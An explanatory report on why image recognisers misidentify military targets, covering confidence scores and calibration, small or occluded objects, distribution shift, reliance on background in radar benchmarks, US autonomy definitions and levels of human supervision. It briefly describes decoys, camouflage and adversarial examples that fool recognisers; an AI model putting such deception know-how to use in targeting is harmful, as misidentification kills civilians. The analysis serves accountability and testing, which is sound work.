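# Image recognition errors in military target identification, and the limits of partial automation

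## How target recognition works and where people supervise it

Target identification means establishing what an object is, whose it is and whether armed forces may attack it. For a long time, people did this by eye, from lookout posts or by studying aerial photographs and video. Militaries now give part of the work to a recogniser, which is software that finds objects in sensor images and assigns each a label and a score. Usually, a person then approves or rejects the software's proposals, or at least watches them.

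*Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Those ten projects' tasks include identifying targets automatically. Three of the ten officials did not know whether their systems would be monitored continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

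Monitoring matters because both the recogniser and the person supervising it can make mistakes. The recogniser can label a farm vehicle a rocket launcher, and the person can accept that label or reject a correct one. How often each error happens, and whether some division of the work does better than either alone, are empirical questions. The answers depend a good deal on the exact steps between the camera and the weapon.

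### From image to attack

Suppose a drone films a truck on a dirt road. If each pixel covers 20 centimetres of ground, a truck seven metres long and two and a half metres wide fills about 35 by 12 pixels. Those 420 or so pixels are nearly all the recogniser has to work with, and they don't show the number plate or what is under the tarpaulin.

The software first draws a box around the patch where it finds an object. It then gives the box a type. In a common design the network computes a raw number *z* for every type on its list and converts these numbers into scores:

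score of type *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … ]

With raw numbers of 3.0 for truck, 1.0 for tank and 0.5 for bus, the scores are 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07, and the screen shows "truck, 0.82". The formula makes the scores add up to one, but it doesn't guarantee that 82 of every 100 boxes with that score contain trucks. Agreement between confidence and actual accuracy is called calibration, and developers have to measure it separately. They also set a threshold, perhaps 0.5, below which the software shows nothing. A label with a high score can still be wrong, for example because the viewing angle is awkward or the terrain is unlike the training images.

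Next the software links boxes from frame to frame into a track, so that the truck keeps the same track after it passes behind a tree. The track also pools the labels from each frame, and ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second yields 300 labels. These amount to far fewer than 300 independent readings because the truck's shape, lighting and angle stay roughly the same, so whatever caused a wrong label in one frame will probably cause it in the next.

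An analyst then looks at the footage, using the box and label as a cue, which is a machine-made mark that directs someone's attention to a possible target. The analyst can replay the footage and compare it with other information, such as earlier flights, intercepted radio traffic, and a map of hospitals and aid routes. If the analyst agrees with the label, the case goes to a commander with the authority to order an attack, and only then to the crew or the weapon. The commander often has a legal adviser at hand.

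According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. Software that merges many sources supports these crews. Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield management system, takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through chatbots. In such a system, the commander may see a truck only as a labelled symbol on a map, with no way to tell whether its confidence score was 0.82 or 0.99.

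### Why "truck" is a visual label and "lawful target" is not

Detection means noticing that an object is present, and classification means naming its type. Shape, size and heat are often enough for both. Identification means establishing which side the object belongs to and whether forces may attack it. This depends largely on information outside the image. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so a correct "T-72" label does not show whose tank it is.

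A truck is harder still because its legal status can change with its use. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A civilian truck carrying shells to a gun battery can meet that test, but it doesn't when it carries flour to a village bakery the next day, even though its image may be identical on both days.

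Even when a target is lawful, commanders must avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as the Turkish outlet Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. Those judgements depend on who else is on the road, which weapon is available and whether waiting an hour would spare anyone.

A recogniser's test score measures only how accurately it labels objects. If the software labels an aid agency's truck "truck", its developers will count the answer as correct, even though someone later in the targeting process may still kill the driver.

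### Terms for errors

A false alarm is a flag on something that is not a target. A miss is a real target that the recogniser fails to flag. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that the recogniser flags.

Say that 1,000 vehicles pass the camera and 50 of them are real targets, which makes the base rate (the share of real targets among everything examined) 5%. The recogniser flags 80 vehicles, 40 of them correctly. It has produced 40 false alarms and 10 misses:

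- precision = 40 / (40 + 40) = 50%
- recall = 40 / (40 + 10) = 80%

It has also correctly not flagged 910 of the 950 harmless vehicles, or 96%. All three percentages describe the same performance, and a vendor who quotes only the last one will give a buyer too favorable an impression of the product. Lowering the score threshold would catch some of the ten missed targets but would usually add false alarms.

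People who work with these flags also make errors. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, either by accepting a wrong flag or by missing something the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. An analyst's acceptance rate is not enough to identify either error, because it has to be compared with how often the flags are right. An analyst who accepts nine flags in ten is too trusting if half of them are wrong, but too sceptical if all of them are right.

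### Degrees of human involvement

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978. It runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts and decides whether to tell anyone. Arrangements for attacking targets fit roughly onto that scale as follows.

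| Arrangement | The machine's part | The person's part | Nearest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Marks and labels the truck | Decides whether it is a target, then acts | 1 |
| Recommendation | Proposes the truck as a target, perhaps ranked against others | Follows or ignores the proposal | 2–4 |
| Approval before attack | Prepares the attack and waits | Has to say yes | 5 |
| Power to veto | Attacks unless someone stops it | Can say no in time | 6 |
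| No further human action | Selects and attacks | Activated the weapon earlier | 7–10 |

Moving from approval to veto reverses the effect of doing nothing. If the machine must wait for approval, a distracted operator or a broken radio link leaves the truck unharmed, but if the operator can only veto the attack, the same failure lets the machine destroy it.

The first row of the table fits the scale badly. Software that scans hours of video and labels every vehicle in it automates a great deal of work, but it ranks very low because the scale measures the automation of decisions. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this by splitting the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone system might score high on acquisition and analysis, low on choice because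 a person picks the target, and high on execution because the missile steers itself.

They advised setting each level of automation according to its effect on the people involved, how reliable the machine is and how serious a wrong outcome would be. Where errors are dangerous, they recommended automating the handling of information more than the choice of action, because people who only watch a machine decide tend to become complacent and lose track of the situation.

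In partial automation, a machine does part of the work of identifying or engaging a target and a person does another part. This definition covers most of the table. The everyday phrase "human in the loop" is vaguer because it doesn't specify which of the four functions the person performs.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the US definitions

Decision-support software gives people information or recommendations, and they decide whether to use force and act on that decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects the target and applies force itself. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) drew this distinction in a 2025 comparison of the two. The same recogniser could be used in either.

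Decision support can nonetheless operate on a very large scale. US forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify nearly a thousand targets in the first day of the war with Iran, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in the Russian-language RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"). Whether a case like this counts as decision support depends on what people did with the list. Anews notes that public information often leaves people's role in individual attacks unclear.

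States have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The most detailed national definition is in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ..." This expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, which attack without further input unless a person overrides them. Weapons that need a person's approval before they attack fall outside the American definition.

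A semi-autonomous weapon system may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. As long as the operator makes that selection, the system may find, track and identify potential targets, cue the operator to them, prioritize the selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition to them.

The glossary defines target selection narrowly. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who picks out four tanks at a crossroads has therefore selected a target. If the instruction is to attack any tank of a given model in the valley, the weapon selects the target and counts as autonomous.

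The definition does not specify how much thought must go into the selection. An analyst who studies the truck for ten minutes and one who clicks "yes" on every box both select a target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous in both cases. Elsewhere in the directive, the department addresses the quality of that judgement by requiring operator training, realistic testing and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand.

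Misidentification also fits awkwardly under "unintended engagement", the department's main term for things going wrong. The term means the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. But someone who approves a strike on a bakery truck, believing it is a launcher, did in one sense intend to hit that truck. The definition of "failure" fits better because it covers human error, faulty interaction between person and machine, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations.

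Many people, including some US officers, believe the directive requires a human to authorise every engagement. Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said so publicly in February 2021. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* states that he was wrong about the text then in force. The 2023 text does not require this either. It calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are some supervised defensive systems that fire only at materiel.

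These definitions are due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and RTVI reported that no new version had appeared by the end of the month, so the 2023 wording remains the latest published. One proposal for the update, from CSIS, is to count targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

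The department's targeting doctrine has changed faster. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unreleased revision approved in April 2026. The revision contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, where a person initiates the action, with future ones in which AI initiates it and people monitor. It also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the reply concerns systems in service now and the doctrine's new chapter is about later ones. A weapon that starts an attack on its own would be autonomous under the 2023 definition, even if a person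 were watching and could call it off.

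## Why image recognisers mistake one object for another

Decision-support displays, systems that require human approval, and supervised weapons all start from the label a recogniser gives an object. That label can be wrong for several reasons, which need different remedies. Higher-resolution images help with some errors and more training images with others, while a few would occur even with a perfect camera. In many cases, the wrong label comes out of the same final calculation, in which the network divides its confidence among a fixed list of classes.

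### A forced choice among known classes

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, and a colour picture as three such grids. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and, in a common design, sets negative totals to zero. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels or a long thin shape above a box. The last layer produces one raw number *z* for each class.

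During training, software runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts its weights slightly so that the correct class gets a higher number relative to the others. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) compares this to fitting a curve through known points. The curve is usually accurate where the points lie close together. In a wide gap between points, it can be far off, but it still returns a value, and nothing about that value shows that it is a guess.

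The softmax, the formula from the previous section that turns these raw numbers into scores, divides the exponential of each class's raw number by the sum of the exponentials for all the classes. Suppose a recogniser is given a picture of a concrete pump, a civilian truck with a long folded boom on its back, but none of its four classes is for concrete pumps. The picture matches none of them well, but it looks more like a rocket launcher than a car.

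| Class | Raw number for the concrete pump | Raw number for a real launcher | Score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | 1.2 | 9.2 | 0.80 |
| Military truck | −0.8 | 7.2 | 0.11 |
| Tank | −1.5 | 6.5 | 0.05 |
| Car | −2.0 | 6.0 | 0.03 |

The real launcher's raw numbers are all 8 higher. This multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(8), which cancels, so the two vehicles get identical scores. The scores depend only on the gaps between the raw numbers, not on the overall strength of the match. A score of 0.80 therefore shows that "launcher" scored far higher than the other three labels, but not that any of the four is correct.

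According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), traditional classifiers in general must put every input into one of the classes they were trained on. Some detectors score each class separately, so the concrete pump could score low in every class, but it won't necessarily do so. Developers can also add an "other" class, but it covers only the kinds of "other" they thought to collect. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that hiding low scores helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem. In the example, the pump scores well above a threshold of 0.5.

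A network's confidence does not necessarily fall as pictures become less like its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for a very common type of network, which sets negative totals to zero. Such networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every raw number is a straight-line function of the input. When almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one region, where each raw number equals α times a slope plus a constant. The gaps between the classes' raw numbers then grow with α, and the top score approaches 1.

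Real images can't be that far from the training data because pixel values have a maximum, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to images directly. They also showed that another kind of network gives all classes nearly equal scores far from its training data. High confidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the network's design, but the designs that produce it are very popular.

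### Too little of the vehicle in the picture

The truck in the previous section's drone footage covered about 420 pixels (35 by 12). In a common benchmark, an object counts as small if it covers fewer than 1,024 pixels (32 by 32). *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors on footage from STORE, a European defence project. All of them performed worst on small objects seen from the air.

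Some detail is lost inside the software. Liezenga and colleagues ran their detectors at 640 by 640 pixels, a common setting. If the original frame is 1,920 pixels wide, shrinking it reduces the truck to about 12 by 4 pixels. The network's layers then summarise the picture on coarser and coarser grids, where a single cell may cover 32 pixels in each direction. By then a gun barrel one pixel wide has disappeared, and a launcher, a concrete pump and a flatbed carrying pipes can all be reduced to the same oblong.

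Smoke, trees or snow can hide a vehicle even when it takes up many pixels. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues painted grey marks over photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. Scattered specks, which imitated snow and rain, impaired recognition more than solid blocks or bars covering the same share of the picture.

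Specks probably disrupt recognition more than a solid block does because of how networks combine pixels. A convolutional network, the older design, builds its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Specks spoil nearly all of these neighbourhoods, while a solid block leaves those beside it intact. Transformers compare patches from across the whole picture from the start, and specks affected them less than a convolutional network that was equally accurate on clean photographs, though still substantially. Heat maps of which pixels influenced one transformer's label showed that the emphasis had already begun to shift from the vehicle to the background when simulated rain covered only 20% of the picture.

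Camouflage disrupts the same features without blocking the camera's view of the vehicle. Paint and netting break up the outline and make the vehicle's texture more like that of the ground, so the network has less information for telling the two apart. People also have trouble recognising a well-camouflaged tank, which is why armies used camouflage long before image recognisers existed.

### When the pictures change

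Distribution shift is a difference between the images a recogniser was trained on and those it processes in use. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes it as one source of worsening performance after deployment. Training reduces the average error on the training images, and a network can reach a low average error with weights that work only on images of the same roads, taken in the same season with the same camera.

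Image recognisers can make more mistakes when they see an object from an angle far from those in their training images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), Mousa Shaya trained networks to tell 40 civilian vehicle models apart in images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes. Shaya trained the networks at some depression angles (how steeply the radar points down) and tested them at others. With the amount of training data fixed, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. Shaya suggests that shadows and the strongest reflections change too much with the angle, but didn't test this.

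Weather, season and sensor can have similar effects. A network trained on summer footage may rely on a dark vehicle's shadow against pale dust, and fresh snow changes the look of both the shadow and the ground. On a thermal camera, a tank with its engine running has a bright patch that a tank parked overnight lacks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute, Jatho and Kroll (2022) write that adding distorted images to the training set helps less than one would expect. Models trained on one kind of distortion can match or beat people on that kind, they write, but the gain doesn't carry over to others.

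### Learning the ground instead of the vehicle

Training reinforces any pattern that helps a network separate the classes. If the tanks in a training set stand on gravel and the lorries on asphalt, the network can score well by telling gravel from asphalt. It will then tend to classify a lorry on gravel as a tank.

Something similar happened with MSTAR, a US collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 picture to zero, which removed the vehicle and left a thin border of ground. A network trained and tested on these borders still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this reliance on the ground partly to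 how the data were collected. The ground textures, and the brightness of vehicles relative to the ground, were similar in the training and test pictures, so a network that had memorised the ground still scored well on the test.

A newer collection with several scenes has the same weakness. Shaya's networks reached 63.3% accuracy on it with the vehicle blanked out, against 2.5% for guessing. The position of the blanked square explains little of this, because a network Shaya trained on position alone reached only 5.2%.

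Relying on the background becomes harmful when the scene changes. Shaya trained networks on pictures from two plain landscapes and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes. The networks identified 22.8% of vehicles correctly from the full picture, and 30.8% when everything outside the vehicle's immediate surroundings was blanked out, because the links they had learned between ground and vehicle were wrong in the new scenes. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) adds a term in training meant to discourage reliance on the background. A simpler precaution is to run Shaya's blanking test before trusting a high score.

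### Missing classes and bad labels

No training set contains every military and civilian vehicle that might appear on a battlefield. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Known Meets Unknown* that unknown objects are most troublesome when they resemble a known class, because the two overlap in the network's internal features and the network wrongly gives the unknown object a high score. Leaving concrete pumps out of the training set is therefore more dangerous than leaving out swimming pools, because a concrete pump looks more like a military vehicle.

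Adding training pictures from a new angle for only some vehicle types can make a network worse at recognising the others from that angle. Shaya trained a network on pictures of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, the network named 9.0% of the ten correctly, compared with 22.4% when no type had training pictures at 60 degrees. It gave 89.5% of the 60-degree pictures of those ten types a name from the group of 30, where random guessing would have given 75%, apparently because it had learned to associate the steep view with that group. Shaya calls these errors confident, but the experiment recorded only which labels the network chose, not its confidence scores.

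An air force could easily create this situation by photographing the enemy's tanks, but not the local lorries, from a new altitude. The recogniser would do well in tests on the tanks at that altitude.

Broad labels can also cause confusion, because a recogniser that labels both a school bus and a tank "vehicle" is correct each time but does not distinguish between them. Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, army trucks, cars and buses into this one class so that they could test civilian detectors on military footage. This was reasonable for their purpose, and they point out that a person would still have to judge what threat a vehicle posed.

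Wrong labels are harder to notice than crude ones. If annotators tag every pickup near a front line as military, training pushes the network to do the same. On a test set labelled by the same annotators, the error will then count as a correct answer. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) warns that biased assumptions about what enemies look like can lead to civilians being labelled as threats.

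The opinion outlet Responsible Statecraft gives the example of American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen, which sometimes hit people because they were men of military age living in a particular town. A model trained on records of those strikes could likewise treat such men as targets. Laurie Blank of Emory University calls errors like this, which are made during training, years before anyone fires, "temporal accountability collapse".

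It's often hard to tell what caused a single mistake. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 demonstration in which an executive of a military sensor company boasted that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The video showed a tree and a person walking through a car park marked as identical targets. Too few pixels, a missing class for trees or an overly broad "target" class could each have produced that result.

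### Tracks that jump, and deliberate deception

Even if a recogniser labels every picture correctly, the software can attach a label to the wrong vehicle. Tracking software usually predicts where each vehicle will be in the next frame and assigns the track to the detected vehicle that best fits the prediction. When two vehicles pass each other under trees, that may be the wrong one. The track keeps its history, so a van can end up with the label of a launcher that an analyst confirmed ten minutes earlier. Combining labels over time normally reduces errors, but here it delays the correction. If the software takes a simple majority and has stored 300 frames of "launcher", it needs more than ten seconds of correct labels at 30 frames a second to change its answer.

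Jatho and Kroll describe a fatal mix-up of this kind from July 1988, involving radar tracks instead of pictures. The Aegis combat system on the USS *Vincennes* had reassigned an Iranian airliner's tracking number to a distant fighter. When asked about the old number, an operator correctly reported a descending fighter, and the ship then shot down the airliner.

An opponent can also cause errors on purpose. A dummy tank has the shape the recogniser was trained to find, so the label "tank" fits the image even though the object is a decoy. Disguising military equipment as civilian can cause the opposite error, in which a real target is labelled civilian. It also endangers real civilians, because soldiers who have encountered such disguises may begin to distrust ordinary vehicles.

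Neural networks can also mislabel adversarial examples, which are inputs altered specifically to produce a wrong label. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) takes its title from one such example and discusses people as "fail-safe" actors in these cases. A person can catch the error because the altered image may still look like a bus, but only if they examine the picture as well as the label.

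Combining cameras with other sensors makes deception harder in one respect, because a false target has to fool all of them. But Jatho and Kroll warn that each extra sensor also gives an opponent more inputs to manipulate, and they consider the net effect an open question.

### Why scores stay high when accuracy falls

A recogniser is perfectly calibrated if its scores match its accuracy or, in symbols, if P(correct | score = *p*) = *p* for every *p*. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort the predictions into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps according to how many predictions each bin holds:

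ECE = sum over bins of (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share correct in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose a recogniser labels 100 objects. It gives 60 of them an average score of 0.90 and gets 45 right, or 75%. It gives the other 40 an average score of 0.60 and gets 22 right, or 55%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured how expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, changes as pictures get worse. They added a simple classifier to each of 16 image networks and tested them on satellite and aerial scenes, first clean and then with five levels of artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. On clean pictures, the networks averaged 84% accuracy and an ECE of just under 0.04. Average accuracy fell to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at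 the fifth, where the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the network. Almost all the miscalibration was overconfidence.

At the fifth grade, cloud covers the whole picture, so low accuracy is expected. The more important result is that the confidence scores did not fall along with accuracy.

Lehmann and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In networks previously trained on satellite or aerial imagery, the internal features changed relatively little when cloud or noise covered the scene, even though the information needed for a correct answer was disappearing. Given similar features, the last layer produced similar raw numbers and similarly high scores. The evidence is correlational, and they present this explanation as a hypothesis. Their scenes showed land use rather than weapons, and the damage was synthetic, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to a drone feed. The direction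 of the error probably does carry over, since it appeared with all three kinds of damage.

Standard repairs did not fix this. Temperature scaling divides every raw number by a constant *T* before the softmax. With *T* = 2, raw numbers of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5 give a top score of 0.60 instead of 0.82. Developers choose *T* on clean pictures, where it can work well, but the constant stays the same in fog. Averaging several classifiers did not fix the problem either. A third method roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures.

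Newer training methods may make confidence scores more reliable. On standard sets of small everyday images, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a lower expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between confidence and accuracy, than most competing methods at every level of image corruption. Until something similar works on military footage, a rule that sends only low-confidence labels to a person will miss errors the recogniser makes with high confidence.

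### What larger models improve

Vision-language models learn from very large collections of pictures with captions. CLIP, the best-known early one, converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. To classify a vehicle in a picture, the user supplies phrases such as "a photo of a T-72 tank" and the software picks the one that best matches the picture. The user can add a class by writing a new phrase instead of collecting thousands of labelled pictures, which is attractive when few pictures of a new enemy vehicle exist.

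The model must still choose one of the phrases supplied, and its scores still need careful interpretation. Suppose an image's similarities to three phrases are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22. Applying the softmax directly gives a top score of 0.34, barely above an even split. If the similarities are first multiplied by 100, the top score is 0.95. The image and the ranking are unchanged, so the apparent confidence depends heavily on a scaling constant. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) accordingly treats the raw scores of such models as too low, and those of ordinary classifiers as likely to become somewhat overconfident under distribution shift.

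Larger models and better training clearly help. The largest model van Woerden and colleagues tested was the most accurate and also kept the most of its accuracy behind simulated snow and bars, though specks remained harder than blocks even for that model. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of one model on military pictures, its accuracy on clean photographs rose from about 56% to 84%. With snow over 30% of the picture, however, the retrained version scored 43%, compared with 49% for the original. Retraining the whole network avoided that reversal.

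Military vehicles are also rare in the captioned pictures that these models learn from. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) compared how one model grouped pictures of dogs and of military vehicles. It grouped the dogs neatly by breed, but did not consistently group vehicles from three videos of the war in Ukraine by type. When the researchers tried to filter out the vehicle and sort the pictures by surroundings, the groups largely followed the video each picture came from. They suspect that the model had not learned to separate the vehicles from their surroundings because its training pictures showed each type in too few settings. The same model correctly identified more than 80% of the vehicles in two of the videos and 45% in the third, which had poor picture quality.

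Specialised radar models also rely on the background. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, against one pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two scored about the same on full pictures, but with the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was 4 to 6 points more accurate, because it had learned to use the background more.

These experiments used compact models that developers can run and retrain themselves, and the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026 may well do better. General benchmarks are a poor guide to how much better. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that they mostly assess reasoning and language, and overlook the ability to tell similar objects apart. Anyone who needs a model to distinguish a BMP-1 from a BTR-80 has to test it on that task.

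### What the picture doesn't contain

If 100 trucks look identical in every detail a camera records, a recogniser that has only the picture gives them all the same label. If 30 of the trucks carry shells and 70 carry flour, labelling them all civilian produces 30 errors and labelling them all military produces 70. No network can reliably make fewer than 30 errors, however large it is and however much data its developers collect. In general, if a share *q* of the objects that produce the same picture are military, the lowest achievable error rate for that picture is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*.

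A sharper camera can sometimes distinguish trucks carrying shells from similar-looking trucks, for instance by showing that they sit lower on their axles. Watching where a truck was loaded can also help, but that relies on information about its history rather than its appearance. Once the remaining trucks look the same, further work on the recogniser won't help tell them apart.

The same limit applies to identifying people, often with higher stakes. A man digging beside a road may be laying a mine or a water pipe. A soldier lying still may be aiming, unconscious or dead, and the law of armed conflict forbids attacking one who is out of action through wounds. Raised hands can show surrender, but a soldier who has decided to give up and hasn't yet moved looks like one who is still fighting. Jatho and Kroll point out that human observers work out why something in a scene might be a target as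 well as what it looks like. Observers can still misjudge what the digging man is doing.

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that because machines can't recognise such cues, the weapons violate the principle of distinction, the rule that attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that these critics misread the rule and describe the weapons inaccurately. The dispute is partly about the law, and a weapon used where no civilians can be present might need far less ability to tell combatants from civilians than one used in a town. But a better image won't show whether a person is a lawful target if that depends only on the person's intention.

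## What tests of military recognisers have measured

Testers give the software pictures whose correct labels they already know and count how often its answers match. The tests don't cover who or what is a lawful target. The result depends heavily on which pictures the testers choose. One type of network named 99% of vehicles correctly on one set of radar images and 23% on another.

### The radar benchmark that networks have nearly solved

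The standard test on MSTAR, the American collection of radar images from the 1990s, is quite easy. In Shaya's description, a network learns from 3,671 pictures of ten vehicle types taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees, then names the vehicles in 3,203 pictures taken at 15 degrees. Shaya's network named 99.1% correctly. The angle changes by only two degrees, each vehicle sits in the centre of its picture, and most of the public pictures come from the same place. None of the ten types is a civilian car or bus, so the score doesn't measure how often a network mistakes one for a military vehicle. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of radar target recognition studies still rely on this collection.

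Researchers have warned since 2004 that recognisers can score well on MSTAR by using the ground around the vehicle. In an experiment by Belloni and colleagues that Shaya cites, a trained classifier scored 98% on full pictures. Its accuracy fell to 33% when the researchers removed the ground and to 27% when they masked the vehicle. The blanked areas may have caused part of both falls, if the training pictures had none. But a network that Shaya trained on the vehicles alone scored 98.5%, so the vehicle's radar image contains enough information for a nearly perfect result. A network that is also given the ground can score well while learning less from the vehicle.

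Li and colleagues put a number on the ground's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. With two contributors, the vehicle's share is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds when the ground is already visible:

vehicle's share = ½ × [(vehicle alone − neither) + (both − ground alone)]

In Shaya's MSTAR tests, accuracy was 98.5% with the vehicle alone, 74.9% with the ground alone and 99.1% with both. Guessing would give 10%. Under the formula, the vehicle accounts for 56 of the 89 percentage points above guessing and the ground for 33. Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of picture, so these shares describe how much usable information each region contains, not how much of it any single network used.

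### New scenes and new angles

Liu and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. A contractor flew a drone-mounted radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene at four depression angles. The team reports 194,324 images, though Shaya points out that this counts each picture twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. They then compared ten classification methods under familiar and unfamiliar conditions, on a task where random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

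| What differed between training and test pictures | Best accuracy among the ten methods |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (a random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (15° in training, 30° to 60° in the test) | 43.1% |
| Scene (plain ground in training; city, factory and woodland in the test) | 33.6% |
| Direction the vehicle faced (a sixth of the circle in training, the rest in the test) | 29.0% |

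Even the 96.4% is probably too high. Pictures of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, as Shaya notes, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

A buyer who looked only at the first row, the random split, could also choose badly, because the method that did best on unfamiliar facing directions came last of the ten there, at 76.4%. Rankings in the harder tests can change too. SARATR-X, the specialised radar model from the previous section, beat ConvNeXt, a general-purpose image network, by three points in Liu and colleagues' scene test, but lost to it by six in Shaya's version, which used a different training recipe.

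The collection omits some conditions that matter in war. The contractor flew mostly at night, in light wind and dry weather, and the vehicles stood well apart, so the images include no crowded car parks. Each of the harder tests also changes only one condition. An army that moves its drones to another country may face new terrain, angles and vehicles all at once, and the combined loss in performance can't be predicted simply by adding up these results.

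### Camera footage that no model had seen

Developers may also have unknowingly trained on the test pictures in public benchmarks. Liezenga and colleagues avoided this problem by using private footage from STORE, the European defence project. They ran off-the-shelf detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 videos recorded at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway.

A detector has to find objects as well as name them, so the researchers used average precision instead of accuracy. The tester ranks the software's detections from highest score to lowest and, at each real object in the list, records the precision, which is the share of detections so far that are correct. If a video contains three tanks and the detector lists a tank, a bush and another tank, precision is 1 at the first tank, 2/3 at the second and 0 for the missed one, which averages to about 0.56.

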